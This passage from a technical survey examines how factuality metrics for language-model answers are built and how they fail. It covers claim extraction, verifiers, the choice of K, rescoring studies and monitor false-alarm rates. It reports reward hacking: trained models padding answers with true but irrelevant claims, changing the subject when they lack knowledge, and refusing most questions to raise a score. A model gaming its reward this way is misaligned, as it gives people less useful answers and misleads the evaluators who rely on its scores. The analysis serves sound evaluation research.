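Xie and Alanwar grouped unrelated items, not several criteria for one answer, so their percentages don't apply directly to rubrics. A rubric usually keeps the same criteria in the same order, which makes the effect harder to notice. But the judge still writes each verdict after the earlier ones, so reordering the criteria or adding one could change the verdicts on criteria whose wording stayed the same. Clear criteria, such as whether the answer gives 1906 as Maren's year of birth, are probably less vulnerable than vague ones.

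Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, and reordering them changes each verdict with a probability of 15%. If the changes are independent and equally likely in both directions, an answer's total score changes by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.15)/10, or about 12 points out of 100. Across 500 answers, the standard deviation of the change in the average score is only about half a point. A benchmark average can therefore look stable while the scores of individual answers are unreliable, which matters if those scores are used to decide who passes or which answers to train a model on.

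Judging the criteria together can also make their errors correlate. If the correlation between the changes is 0.2, the standard deviation for one answer rises from 12 points to about 20.

Averaging over more answers doesn't remove the error if the changes mostly go one way. If joint judging turns 10% of the verdicts from "not met" to "met" and 5% from "met" to "not met", the average score rises by five points however many answers there are. The lenient small judge in Zhang and colleagues' experiment would produce this kind of error. Such a judge is also less able to distinguish good answers from better ones. With joint judging, the share of answer pairs with identical total scores rose in seven of the eight settings.

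A lenient judge can also lower a score when the rubric contains penalties, which are criteria with negative weights. Under the earlier rubric, with criteria worth 5, 3, 2 and −4 points, an answer that meets only the criteria worth 5 and 2 should score 0.7. The score rises to 1.0 if the judge wrongly marks the 3-point criterion as met, but falls to 0.3 if it instead wrongly marks the penalty as met.

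Separate calls avoid this influence between criteria and can cost little more. Model providers often charge a tenth of the normal price or less for text that several requests share at the start, if that text is long enough. An evaluator can therefore put the instructions, the question and the answer first and the single criterion last. Xie and Alanwar calculate that separate requests with such a discount can cost less for input than grouped requests without one. The evaluator still has to pay for a separate output for each criterion.

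## Audits of extracted claims

Some researchers inspect the list of claims itself, before a verifier and an aggregation rule turn it into a score. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) showed that this list affects the score. They ran FActScore with six extraction methods on the same biographies, 500 from each of twelve language models, and used the same verifier throughout. The table shows four of the methods.

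| Extraction method | Claims per biography | DecompScore | Average FActScore | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE's prompt | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0 | 54.8 | 51.4 |
| FActScore's prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3 | 55.9 | 52.2 |
| Prompt with new hand-split examples | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0 | 51.1 | 48.2 |
| Grammatical parser | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1 | 35.6 | 36.8 |

The average score ranges from 24.1 to 35.3 across the six extraction methods, and GPT-4 falls below ChatGPT when the parser extracts the claims. In FActScore, these differences count toward the scores of the models that wrote the biographies, although the biographies never changed. Most of the range comes from the parser, since the average scores from the other five methods are within 2.3 points of each other. The parser produced claims such as "Rights are civil" (from a mention of civil rights), which lower the score because an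 encyclopedia is unlikely to support them.

Splitting methods with similar average scores can still give individual models different scores. WiCE's prompt and the hand-split examples both average 33.0, but switching from the first to the second lowers GPT-4's score by 3.7 points and raises the score of Alpaca 13B, a much weaker model, by 3.8. The gap between the two models shrinks from 19.7 points to 12.2.

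### Counting faithful claims

Wanner and colleagues propose DecompScore, a measure for extractors that reuses FActScore's method but gives the verifier the original sentence as evidence instead of an encyclopedia page. The score is the average number of claims per biography that the verifier accepts, so it is higher for extractors that produce long lists of claims faithful to the text. The verifier, a small LLaMA model, accepts almost the same number of claims as a second model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another (a correlation of 0.998). But both counts depend mostly on the length of the lists, so the correlation is weak evidence that the models agree on single claims.

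The researchers also recommend discarding every claim that its own sentence doesn't support. With FActScore's prompt, this raised ChatGPT's score from 52.2 to 59.9. The filter removed less than 2% of ChatGPT's claims, which could raise a pooled score by only about one point, so refusals probably explain the rest. The data included replies such as "I'm sorry, I don't have any information", which score close to zero without the filter. The filter removes all their claims, so they drop out of the average. Min and colleagues, who leave out declined prompts, had reported 60.4 for the same biographies.

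A higher DecompScore isn't always better. Huang (2025) points out in *DecMetrics* that an extractor could raise the score by repeatedly paraphrasing the same facts. DecompScore also doesn't directly measure what the extractor left out.

### Coverage and ambiguous sentences

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, measure omissions directly. GPT-4o breaks each sentence into pieces of information, labels each piece verifiable or unverifiable, and checks whether the extracted claims contain it. For their example, "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", a good list of claims includes the stars and stripes but leaves out "iconic". As in the Maren biography, omitting true pieces lowers precision, omitting false ones raises it, and including opinions usually lowers it.

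Their own extractor, Claimify, selects the verifiable content of a sentence, resolves ambiguity, and then splits the result into claims. In the second step, a model assesses whether readers who knew the question and the surrounding text would agree on what the sentence means. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" might mean that both companies did both things, or that each did one. If the context doesn't show which meaning is intended, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear. It discarded 2.4% to 5.4% of sentences, depending on the underlying model.

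Discarding ambiguous sentences avoids checking claims the author may not have meant. However, a monitor that uses Claimify can't flag an error in a discarded sentence, and precision will be too high if the discarded sentences are wrong more often than the rest. Metropolitansky and Larson did not measure how often Claimify identifies ambiguity correctly.

One study compared Claimify with three other extractors on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o to run all four. DnD is an extractor that splits text into claims and decontextualises them in a single prompt.

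| Extractor | Claims | Claims faithful to the text | Verifiable pieces covered | Unverifiable pieces left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |

Claimify best balances including verifiable content with leaving out opinions and advice. DnD covers slightly more of the verifiable content but also includes most of the opinions and advice. VeriScore misses almost half of what it should extract, though some of these omissions would be correct under its own narrower definition of a verifiable claim. GPT-4o supplied the labels, and the researchers agreed with 97% of its coverage labels in a sample of 80 sentences. The coverage figures exclude the 19% of sentences on which GPT-4o and human annotators disagreed about whether there was anything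 to verify, so they probably omit many of the hard cases.

A second audit of VeriScore found far fewer omissions. In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.0 Flash answers along with the claims VeriScore had extracted from them, and asked it to name any missing claims. For every 100 extracted claims, Gemini found 9.5 missing in answers by DeepSeek-R1 and 18.7 in answers by GPT-4o. These were 9% and 16% of the extracted and missing claims combined, compared with 44% of the verifiable pieces in the Claimify test. The texts and units differ, but the method probably matters too. Gemini had to notice omissions unaided, and Fox and colleagues found that judges do this badly. The Claimify test instead starts from a list of what should be there.

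Even the lower figures could affect a ranking. If the missing claims are mostly true, GPT-4o gets less credit under F1@K than DeepSeek-R1 for the same amount of correct material.

### Small claims and self-contained claims

Researchers used to measure decontextualisation by asking people whether a claim made sense on its own. Metropolitansky and Larson instead test whether more context would change the verdict. GPT-4o rewrites each claim with as much context as possible, a search gathers evidence on both versions, and a verifier judges both. For example, an extractor might take "John Smith supports government regulations" from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. The claim makes sense on its own, but if the search found Smith opposing regulation of AI, the verifier would reject the claim even though the original sentence was correct.

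Using Google search, 80.6% of Claimify's claims passed this test, compared with about 78% for each of the others. With Bing, its lead over VeriScore was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Some failures don't change the score, because the verifier accepts both versions for different reasons. For example, an article about a building architect named Miller would support the claim "Miller has been described as an architect", even if the original sentence called a different Miller the architect of an immigration policy.

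The failures that change the verdict partly cancel out. With Google, the verifier accepted 7.4% of VeriScore's claims only in their short form and 4.5% only in their full form. If the verdict on the full form is correct, missing context makes VeriScore's precision about three points too high. For the other extractors, the same calculation gives one to two points.

The verdict on the full form can still be wrong, because the verifier also has to check the added context. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2025) illustrates this problem with a biography of the film director Quentin Tarantino that places him in the wrong era and includes the sentence "He was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema."

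| Order of the steps | Resulting claims | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Split only | He was a director; he worked in 1930s cinema; he was highly influential in directing | 2 of 3 |
| Split, then add context | The same three claims, each with his name and the 1930s | 0 of 3 |
| Add context, then split | Tarantino is an American filmmaker; he was an influential director; he worked in 1930s cinema; he was highly influential in directing | 3 of 4 |

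In the second row, every claim repeats the wrong decade, which obscures what the sentence got right. In the third, the phrase added to identify Tarantino becomes a separate claim. That claim also appears in the list for the preceding sentence, so the biography gets credit several times for one true fact.

In the DnDScore experiments, the average FActScore on the same twelve sets of biographies was 33.0 with splitting only, 46.0 when decontextualisation came after splitting and 44.6 when it came before. Much of this rise is probably a real correction. In a related comparison, adding context changed 16% of the verdicts from unsupported to supported and only about 3% the other way. In nearly half of the changes to supported, the added context had replaced a pronoun.

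To check for repetition, Wanner and colleagues used Core to remove duplicate claims. The score fell by 3.7 points when context was added before splitting and by 0.7 points with splitting alone. These drops are rough estimates of how much repetition inflated the score. Core missed some repetition, leaving several versions of "Dr. Dre was a rapper" in one list. It also prefers informative claims, so repetition may not explain the whole drop.

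DnDScore proposes giving the verifier the self-contained version of a claim as context but having it judge only the small claim. This helped with a biography of the wrestler Fuerza Guerrera, where decontextualisation had added another wrestler's name as an alias. Ordinary verification rejected the self-contained claim that he began his wrestling career, while DnDScore's method accepted the small claim.

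A human check of DnDScore used 100 claims from long answers to questions, all chosen because adding context had changed the verdict. The human labels agreed with DnDScore on 76% of the claims and with ordinary verification of the self-contained claims on 77%.

### False statements that become true

An extractor can also correct an error in the text without anyone noticing, as one did with the false text about the founders of the World Bank. Huang describes a hypothetical case in which a text gives a false birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty and the extractor extracts the correct one. Even a perfect verifier would accept the corrected claim, because it receives only the claim and the evidence.

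Comparing the claims with the original text would reveal the change, and DecMetrics has a measure for this. Correctness is the share of claims that the text supports. If an extractor changed Maren's birth year from 1904 to the correct 1906, correctness would fall to 9/10. Completeness is the estimated probability that the claims together support the original text. To measure repetition, DecMetrics groups claims that imply one another and computes

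semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) log P(C),

where P(C) is the share of the claims in group C. Ten distinct claims about Maren have an entropy of 2.30 (with natural logarithms). Repeating the claim that she was a botanist four more times lowers it to 2.06, whereas DecompScore would rise from 10 to 14. Entropy means little without the other two measures. A small Llama model had by far the highest entropy in Huang's comparison, but the text supported only 11% of its claims.

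DecMetrics might well miss the altered date. Its labels come from a small model that Huang trained on 180 Wikipedia summaries, which another language model had split into claims. For correctness, the unsupported training examples were claims taken from other parts of this material, rather than claims with one changed detail. The labelling model was right on 99% of similar test examples but only 72% of MultiNLI, a general test of whether one sentence follows from another, where standard models scored between 81% and 94%. A high correctness score may therefore show that the claims are on the right subject without ruling out a changed year.

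### Audits of FaStfact and DEER

Wan and colleagues checked SAFE's output by hand for a single 19-sentence answer and counted 39 faults in a list of 57 claims. Many were repetitions, such as "A posteriori knowledge relies on empirical evidence" with and without "for justification" at the end. Others were too vague to check, such as "The implications are significant." SAFE's relevance step also deleted a valid definition of a priori knowledge. Repeating a true claim raises precision, while vague claims tend to lower it. One answer is too small a sample to estimate how often these faults occur.

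The researchers blame much of this on extracting claims one sentence at a time. Their own system, FaStfact, gives the extractor a longer passage. To test it, ten annotators corrected its claims and verdicts for 400 answers. On average they left 14.8 claims per answer unchanged, reworded 0.9, removed 1.2 and added 2.2. They agreed with 93% of the verdicts, where only differences that affect the score counted as disagreements.

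Because the annotators started from FaStfact's output, these figures probably make it look better than it is, as does the comparison with rival systems on the same labels. Errors on different tasks cancel out in the final score, which is therefore close to the corrected one (0.780 against 0.792). FaStfact scored biographies 0.155 too high and one set of open-ended questions 0.115 too low.

The number of claims FaStfact extracted was closest to the annotators' number when it processed at least 28 sentences at a time. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for long research reports, tested batch size in more detail. It compared the extracted claims with a list by experts, who found 7.22 claims per paragraph. A language model decided which of the experts' claims the extracted list covered.

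| Extractor | Sentences per call | Claims per paragraph | Experts' claims covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 7.91 | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 7.06 | 92.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 5.54 | 92.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 5.19 | 90.7% |

With GPT-5.2, doubling the batch size brought the number of extracted claims closer to the experts' number, but the extracted claims covered fewer of the experts' claims. This would look like an improvement in a test that only compares counts, like the one for FaStfact. GPT-5-mini covered about 91% of the experts' claims while extracting only 72% as many claims as they did, so it must have merged some. Merging can make a text lose credit for true details.

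DEER then sorts the claims by whether they can be checked against outside sources, with an F1 score of about 80. A claim wrongly sorted as uncheckable never reaches the verifier, so any error in it doesn't affect the verification results.

In verification, GPT-5-mini did better with larger batches of claims. When it checked claims against the full source, its F1 score was 87.3 with one claim at a time, 90.9 with ten and 91.6 with twenty. Zhang, Li and colleagues found the opposite for rubric criteria. The difference may arise because each of DEER's batches contains claims that rely on the same source. When the verifier received only selected passages from the source, F1 fell to 83.1 for batches of ten and 87.3 for batches of twenty. Han and colleagues chose batches of twenty with selected passages, which matches the F1 score of checking claims one at a time against the full source at about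 7% of the cost.

### Better lists and final verdicts

Improving a claim list doesn't necessarily improve the verdict on the text. Huang trained an extractor, DecModel, with the three DecMetrics measures as its reward. The text supported 99.0% of DecModel's claims and 94.8% of those from the much larger Qwen3-32B, though DecModel's claims were slightly less complete (93.7% against 95.7%). Seven verifiers then judged texts from the collection used in *MiniCheck*, passing a text only if every claim passed. All seven were less accurate with DecModel's claims than with the whole text. The best verifier's balanced accuracy was 74.7% on whole texts, 73.3% with GPT-4's claims and 72.4% with DecModel's.

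Huang blames the strict rule, because a complete list includes minor claims that are hard to verify. The experiment shows that an extractor can do well in an audit and still make every verifier less accurate. There are no DecMetrics scores for GPT-4's lists, however, so we can't tell whether the better of the two lists led to the worse verdicts.

When a score is a ratio, fixing only some of the errors behind it can make it less accurate. The extractor that dropped four true claims and one false one from the Maren biography still gave the correct precision of 0.80. A better extractor might recover the four true claims but still miss the false one. Coverage would rise from five claims to nine, but precision would be 8/9, or 0.89, which is too high.

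## Rescoring studies of claim counts and scoring rules

The same text can get a different score if an evaluator extracts its claims again or applies a different rule to the counts. Amatya and colleagues measured how large such changes are. They rebuilt five published methods for training language models to make fewer factual errors: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH. The original papers had used different models, questions and metrics, so nobody could compare their results. Amatya and colleagues trained all five on one base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and scored the answers with VeriScore. The test had 495 requests for biographies and the Alpaca-Fact set of 253 other factual instructions.

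None of the methods was substantially better than the untrained model. The training runs were often shorter than the originals, and the researchers trained each method only once, so the methods might still work at full scale. But several scoring choices changed the results by more than any method improved them.

### Counting the same claims twice

When the researchers ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, fewer than half got identical lists of claims. This overstates the inconsistency, because one reworded claim makes two lists differ. The untrained model's biographies have about 28 claims each. If the extractor reproduced each claim with a probability of 97%, independently of the others, only 43% of the lists would match exactly (0.97^28).

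Other repeat tests also found partial agreement. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) extracted claims three times from the same written reasoning. Claims shared by two lists made up 79% of the distinct claims across the two for one model's reasoning, and 89% for another's. At 79%, two lists of 25 claims would share about 22. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) had a model extract the legal issues from 50 court judgments twice. The two runs agreed less (an F1 score of 78.3%) than two human experts did (88.1%).

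This variation adds noise to scores. Amatya and colleagues scored one model twice on 64 prompts, using SAFE's F1@100, and the two averages differed by 1.51 points (confidence interval −2.05 to 5.04). In their first comparison, the published FactAlign model had beaten its base model by 2.72 points, a lead that noise of this size could explain. They then scored both models in one session on the same 190 prompts. The lead was 2.68 points (confidence interval 1.28 to 4.15), so chance was no longer a good explanation.

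Adding prompts reduces random variation in the average score, and four times as many prompts make the interval about half as wide. A scoring convention shifts the expected score, so adding prompts only makes the estimate of the shifted score more precise. A change in the test itself also causes a shift that extra prompts can't remove. Replacing the 2024 question prompts with a set regenerated in 2026 moved the FactAlign scores by about 19 points for identical models.

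An extractor's tendency to produce long or short lists doesn't average out. For *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak*, Makaiová, Fajčík and Jarolím (2025) collected claims worth checking from readers' comments on news articles. Two annotators reading the same comment differed by 2.07 claims on average, although the average comment contained about three. One annotator had misunderstood the task, which explains part of the gap.

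On a second set of 60 comments, the researchers compared the models' claims with one person's lists, which averaged 2.17 claims. They then told the models how many claims to extract. The similarity score pairs extracted claims with human ones and gives no credit for unpaired claims.

| Model | Extra claims per comment | Extra claims, count known | Similarity | Similarity, count known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
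| GPT-4o mini | +0.43 | −0.36 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | +1.65 | −0.10 | 43.4 | 64.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | +1.23 | −0.07 | 41.3 | 66.9 |

GPT-4o mini ranked first when the models had to choose the number of claims, but last when they were given the number. It ranked first mostly because it produced fewer extra claims. People who compared the lists also chose GPT-4o mini's 38 times when the models had to choose the number, but only 20 times when all the models were given it.

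### Answers without claims

The FAITH method trains on short answers, and the model it produced wrote biographies averaging three words. Most of the model's Alpaca-Fact answers contained no claims, so their precision was undefined (0/0). Amatya and colleagues score such answers as zero, which gives FAITH a precision of 0.101. Leaving them out raises it to 0.781.

The two figures imply that only about one answer in eight contained a claim (0.101/0.781). The lower figure counts an answer with no claims as if everything in it were false, while the higher one leaves out the other seven eighths of the answers. Neither is informative without the share of answers that had no claims.

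KnowRL's published model benefited from a similar convention on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, because the metric excludes refused questions. On 500 questions, training raised the score from 2.00% to 5.71%, but the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. The score rose because the trained model refused 93% of the questions, up from 10% before training.

### The choice of K

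When an answer has no more than K supported claims, the formula for F1@K simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (T + K).

K therefore acts like extra claims in the denominator, so a large K lowers the scores of short answers more than those of long ones. The table compares the Maren biography with a longer, less accurate answer.

| Answer | S | T | Precision | F1@10 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maren biography | 8 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
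| Longer answer | 15 | 25 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The Maren biography wins with K = 10 and loses with K = 20. (With K = 10, the longer answer reaches the recall limit of 1.)

VeriScore's K is a median over the tested models, so a model's score depends on which other models are tested. Amatya and colleagues calculated K for several groups of models and applied each value to the same biographies.

| Models used to set K | K | Untrained model | FactGRPO | FAITH |
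|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve, including five versions of FAITH | 5 | 0.442 | 0.464 | 0.164 |
| Ten | 14 | 0.398 | 0.430 | 0.068 |
| Nine | 20 | 0.371 | 0.399 | 0.049 |
| Six | 23 | 0.357 | 0.382 | 0.043 |
| One | 29 | 0.331 | 0.347 | 0.034 |

The untrained model's score varies by 0.11 on identical text, while FactGRPO's lead over it never exceeds 0.032. The models stay in the same order here, but their relative scores change. Between the first row and the last, the score of FAITH, which gives very short answers, falls by four fifths, while the untrained model's falls by a quarter.

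The choice of K can also determine whether a result is statistically significant. Adding one repeat run of FactGRPO to the group raised K for biographies from 20 to 23, and FactGRPO's one significant gain disappeared even though its answers were the same. Amatya and colleagues therefore kept K fixed, which makes scores comparable within their study, but 20 is only one of several reasonable choices.

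### Relevance and evidence

VeriScore gives credit for any supported claim, even one that doesn't answer the question. Amatya and colleagues used a language model to label each claim relevant or irrelevant, and removed the credit for irrelevant ones. Among the methods that write long answers, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact.

| Precision | Untrained model | FactGRPO |
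|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 0.351 | 0.342 |
| Biographies, relevant claims only | 0.283 | 0.301 |
| Alpaca-Fact | 0.618 | 0.624 |
| Alpaca-Fact, relevant claims only | 0.491 | 0.471 |

On both sets, the filter changes which model ranks first, and the model that gains the lead on one set loses it on the other. None of the four differences between the models is significant, so the table shows that a small lead can easily reverse but doesn't show which model is better.

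Changing the evidence had a larger effect. When the researchers rechecked the biography claims with the same verifier but used the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the untrained model's precision fell from 0.351 to 0.140. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results had supported, and nearly all the claims supported by Wikipedia also had web support. FactGRPO and FLAME had scored below the untrained model but now scored above it, and FactGRPO's lead was significant.

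Two of the researchers then labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic labels. Both judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims. They agreed on whether the web supported the claim for 78% of the claims they both labelled. Where they agreed, their labels matched 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections, so the verifier's mistakes mostly lower the score. If these rates held for all the biographies, the untrained model's precision of 0.35 would rise to about 0.57 (0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35). This estimate is rough because the sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and the calculation leaves out the claims on which the two researchers disagreed.

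The relevance labels had a similar weakness. Annotators confirmed 99% of the "relevant" labels but only 55% of the "irrelevant" ones, so the filter removed many claims that did answer the question. The true effect of irrelevant claims is probably well below the 4 to 15 points that the filter subtracted.

### Rewards that depend on claim counts

These conventions matter more when the score becomes a training reward, because training makes whatever raises the score more common. FactGRPO is Amatya and colleagues' name for a method from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. Its reward is

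S/(1 + T) + λ log(1 + S) + μJ,

where J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The 1 in the first denominator avoids division by zero. In the main version λ is 0 and μ is 0.1, so the first term dominates.

| Answer | S | T | Precision | S/(1 + T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five claims, one false | 4 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Twenty claims, four false | 16 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
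| Five claims, with the error corrected | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Five claims, one false, plus fifteen true but irrelevant | 19 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

At 80% precision, the first term rises from 0.67 to 0.76 when the answer grows from five claims to twenty. Adding true but irrelevant statements raises it further, because they also raise precision. Adding fifteen of them to the five-claim answer raises the term more than correcting its one error does. Adding only three raises it by 0.11, which is more than the 0.1 an answer can get from the judge.

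A model can learn to exploit this without planning to. During training, it writes four answers to each question, and the algorithm makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. If the question is about someone the model has little information about, an answer that guesses at the person's life will contain many false claims. If another answer happens to move on to a general subject that the model usually gets right, it receives a higher reward. The model then becomes slightly more likely to change the subject, and over thousands of questions this can become a habit.

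Chen and colleagues saw this in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes was, their model answered that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Amatya and colleagues found similar answers in a run without the judge's term. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model answered that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the first term of the reward.

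Chen and colleagues' comparison of rewards provides the best evidence that training causes this habit. The win rate is the share of a model's answers that GPT-4o preferred to the untrained model's answers.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and claim count | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
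| Precision and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on count | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, large weight on count | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding both precision and claim count gave the highest precision and the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues read the answers and found many general statements that were correct but had little to do with the question. Adding the judge brought the win rate back above 50%, but a large weight on claim count cancelled that gain.

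Amatya and colleagues' run is weaker evidence of learning. Its reward was higher for biographies with more irrelevant claims, so the incentive exists. But such claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, at the low end of the 36% to 46% range for all the methods with long answers. The run had only a tenth of the original training steps and its reward barely rose, so the model may not have trained long enough to learn to include irrelevant claims.

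Rewards for accuracy can also make answers too short. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model that avoided errors by giving brief, uninformative answers. Adding a reward for the number of claims made the answers longer but less accurate. Rubrics can encourage more claims through criteria that ask for particular content. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), HealthBench answers that met more of these criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.19) and slightly more incorrect ones (0.09), while the error rate did not change.

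*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model, calls the padding problem "redundancy-induced dilution". Its reward groups claims with similar meanings and counts each group once, so a model can't gain by paraphrasing itself. The reward also weights the groups, but the weight measures how closely a claim matches a sentence in the answer, not how well it answers the question. An irrelevant claim could get nearly full weight if it repeats a sentence from the answer almost word for word.

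### Removing repeated and trivial claims

*Core* removes claims between extraction and verification, so it works with FActScore, SAFE and similar methods. To show how trivial or repeated claims can inflate scores, the paper trained two small models, Mistral 7B and GPT-2, to write biographies full of trivial statements ("Adil Rami exist as a person") or paraphrases of a single fact. GPT-2, a model from 2019, reached a FActScore of 82.2% with trivial statements, compared with 54.0% for Mistral's ordinary biographies.

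Core first gives each claim a weight for how informative it is:

weight = −log P(claim | trivial facts).

The trivial facts are statements that hold for almost any subject, such as "Ilse Maren is a person" or "Ilse Maren breathes". A small language model estimates how probable the claim is given these facts. A claim with a probability of 0.99 gets a weight of about 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.05 gets a weight of 3.0. Core also subtracts a small constant from the weight, so claims that follow from the trivial facts get a negative weight.

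An optimiser then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight. It can't select two claims if one implies the other, and a set share of the selected claims must follow from the text they came from. If a biography repeats ten times that Maren was a botanist, only one of those claims can remain. The weights favour a detailed claim over a vaguer one that it implies, so "Maren joined the Botanical Garden in 1931" would normally replace "Maren joined a garden".

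The table shows scores for Mistral's answers, with Core's effect after each arrow.

| Subject and metric | Ordinary answers | Trivial answers | Repetitive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0 → 49.6 | 83.0 → 36.2 | 78.0 → 21.9 |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7 → 61.3 | 84.8 → 29.6 | 80.6 → 14.5 |
| Places, FActScore | 79.9 → 78.3 | 86.7 → 53.7 | 84.9 → 32.7 |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4 → 71.3 | 83.6 → 4.2 | 87.3 → 1.8 |

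In every row, Core ranks the ordinary answers first again. It usually changes their scores only slightly, although they lose 12 points in medicine. The experiment has no human labels to show whether that loss is a correction or an error.

In another test, the researchers falsified about half of the supported facts in ordinary biographies and then added trivial or repetitive sentences. Adding fewer than ten such sentences was enough to raise the FActScore above that of the original, accurate biographies. With Core, the falsified versions never scored higher than the originals.

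These texts are deliberately bad, so the large corrections don't show how much Core would change the scores of normal models. Core's basic weights also do little about irrelevant claims. For example, a fact about immigration law in an answer about Leon Wildes can still count, because it is informative and nothing else in the answer implies it. Core therefore lets an evaluator multiply each claim's weight by 1 if the claim is relevant and by 0 if it isn't. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) has a simpler test for trivial statements, which checks each sentence against the question alone.

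### Weighting claims by importance

A ratio gives the central fact of an answer no more weight than a minor one, even after repeated and irrelevant claims are removed. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters by having a language model remove or falsify the most important fact in answers to 6,733 questions. For example, an altered answer might give the number of planets as nine but still list the correct eight. GPT-4o then labelled the claims that were vital to each answer. The table covers questions with a single correct answer.

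| Measure | Original | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision on vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Recall of vital facts | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

A wrong key fact lowered FActScore by 6 points and precision on vital claims by 24. A missing key fact had almost no effect on either. Recall of vital facts, which uses a list drawn from source documents, fell by about half. The last row is the most sensitive to a wrong fact, but it also flags 45% of the original answers, so it would be a poor way to detect errors. On open-ended requests such as biographies, a wrong fact lowered precision on vital claims by only 7 points. Those answers had 11 vital claims on average, compared with four for the single-answer questions.

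Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, apply importance to recall and replace K with a list of reference facts. Their system retrieves documents about the question, extracts facts from them and merges duplicates. A judge rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, which is how central the fact is to the subject. The importance of a fact is

importance = α(relevance − 1)/4 + β(salience − 1)/4,

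and weighted recall is the total importance of the facts that the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the reference facts.

Suppose α and β are 1 and there are four reference facts about Maren, with importances of 2, 1.5, 0.25 and 0.25. An answer that covers the first two has an unweighted recall of 2/4, or 0.50, and a weighted recall of 3.5/4, or 0.88. Adding facts about gardening in general wouldn't raise either score, because they aren't among the reference facts.

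The score no longer depends on which other models are in the test, but it now depends on which documents the search finds. Jafari and colleagues conclude that models are better at precision than at recall. Their unweighted results support this for biographies, but on LongFact, a set of questions on many topics, three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

Their precision figures also depend heavily on the evidence used to check the claims. Using retrieved Wikipedia documents, they measured a precision of 8% for biographies written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the same model, Amatya and colleagues measured 14% with the subject's Wikipedia article and 35% with web search, and Chen and colleagues measured 26% with web search. The studies used different sets of people and different versions of the extractor and verifier, so the evidence doesn't explain the whole range.

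## Observations from monitoring pipelines

A monitor, which raises an alarm about suspicious outputs or actions, can use the same verifier as a grader, but under harder conditions. Nearly all of its input is harmless, one transcript may contain dozens of statements to check, and a single alarm may stop the system or trigger a review. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) therefore defines a monitor's false alarm risk as the probability of an alarm at any step of a safe sequence.

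Suppose that each transcript contains 50 claims, that the verifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless claims, and that the monitor flags any transcript with at least one flagged claim. If the errors are independent, a harmless transcript has a 0.99^50, or about 61%, chance of passing, so the monitor wrongly flags about 39% of harmless transcripts. If the claims were instead averaged into a grade, the same error rate would only lower a perfect transcript's score from 1.00 to 0.99 on average.

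Now suppose that 1% of transcripts are bad and the monitor catches 90% of those. Out of 10,000 transcripts:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless | 3,910 | 5,990 |

Only 90 of the 4,000 alarms, about 2%, are correct. For half of all alarms to be correct, the verifier could wrongly flag only about one in 5,500 harmless claims.

Requiring two flagged claims reduces the share of harmless transcripts flagged from 39% to 9%, but it also makes the monitor miss more bad ones. If a bad transcript contains only one bad claim, and the verifier flags that claim 90% of the time, the monitor now catches only 36% of bad transcripts, and about 4% of its alarms are correct.

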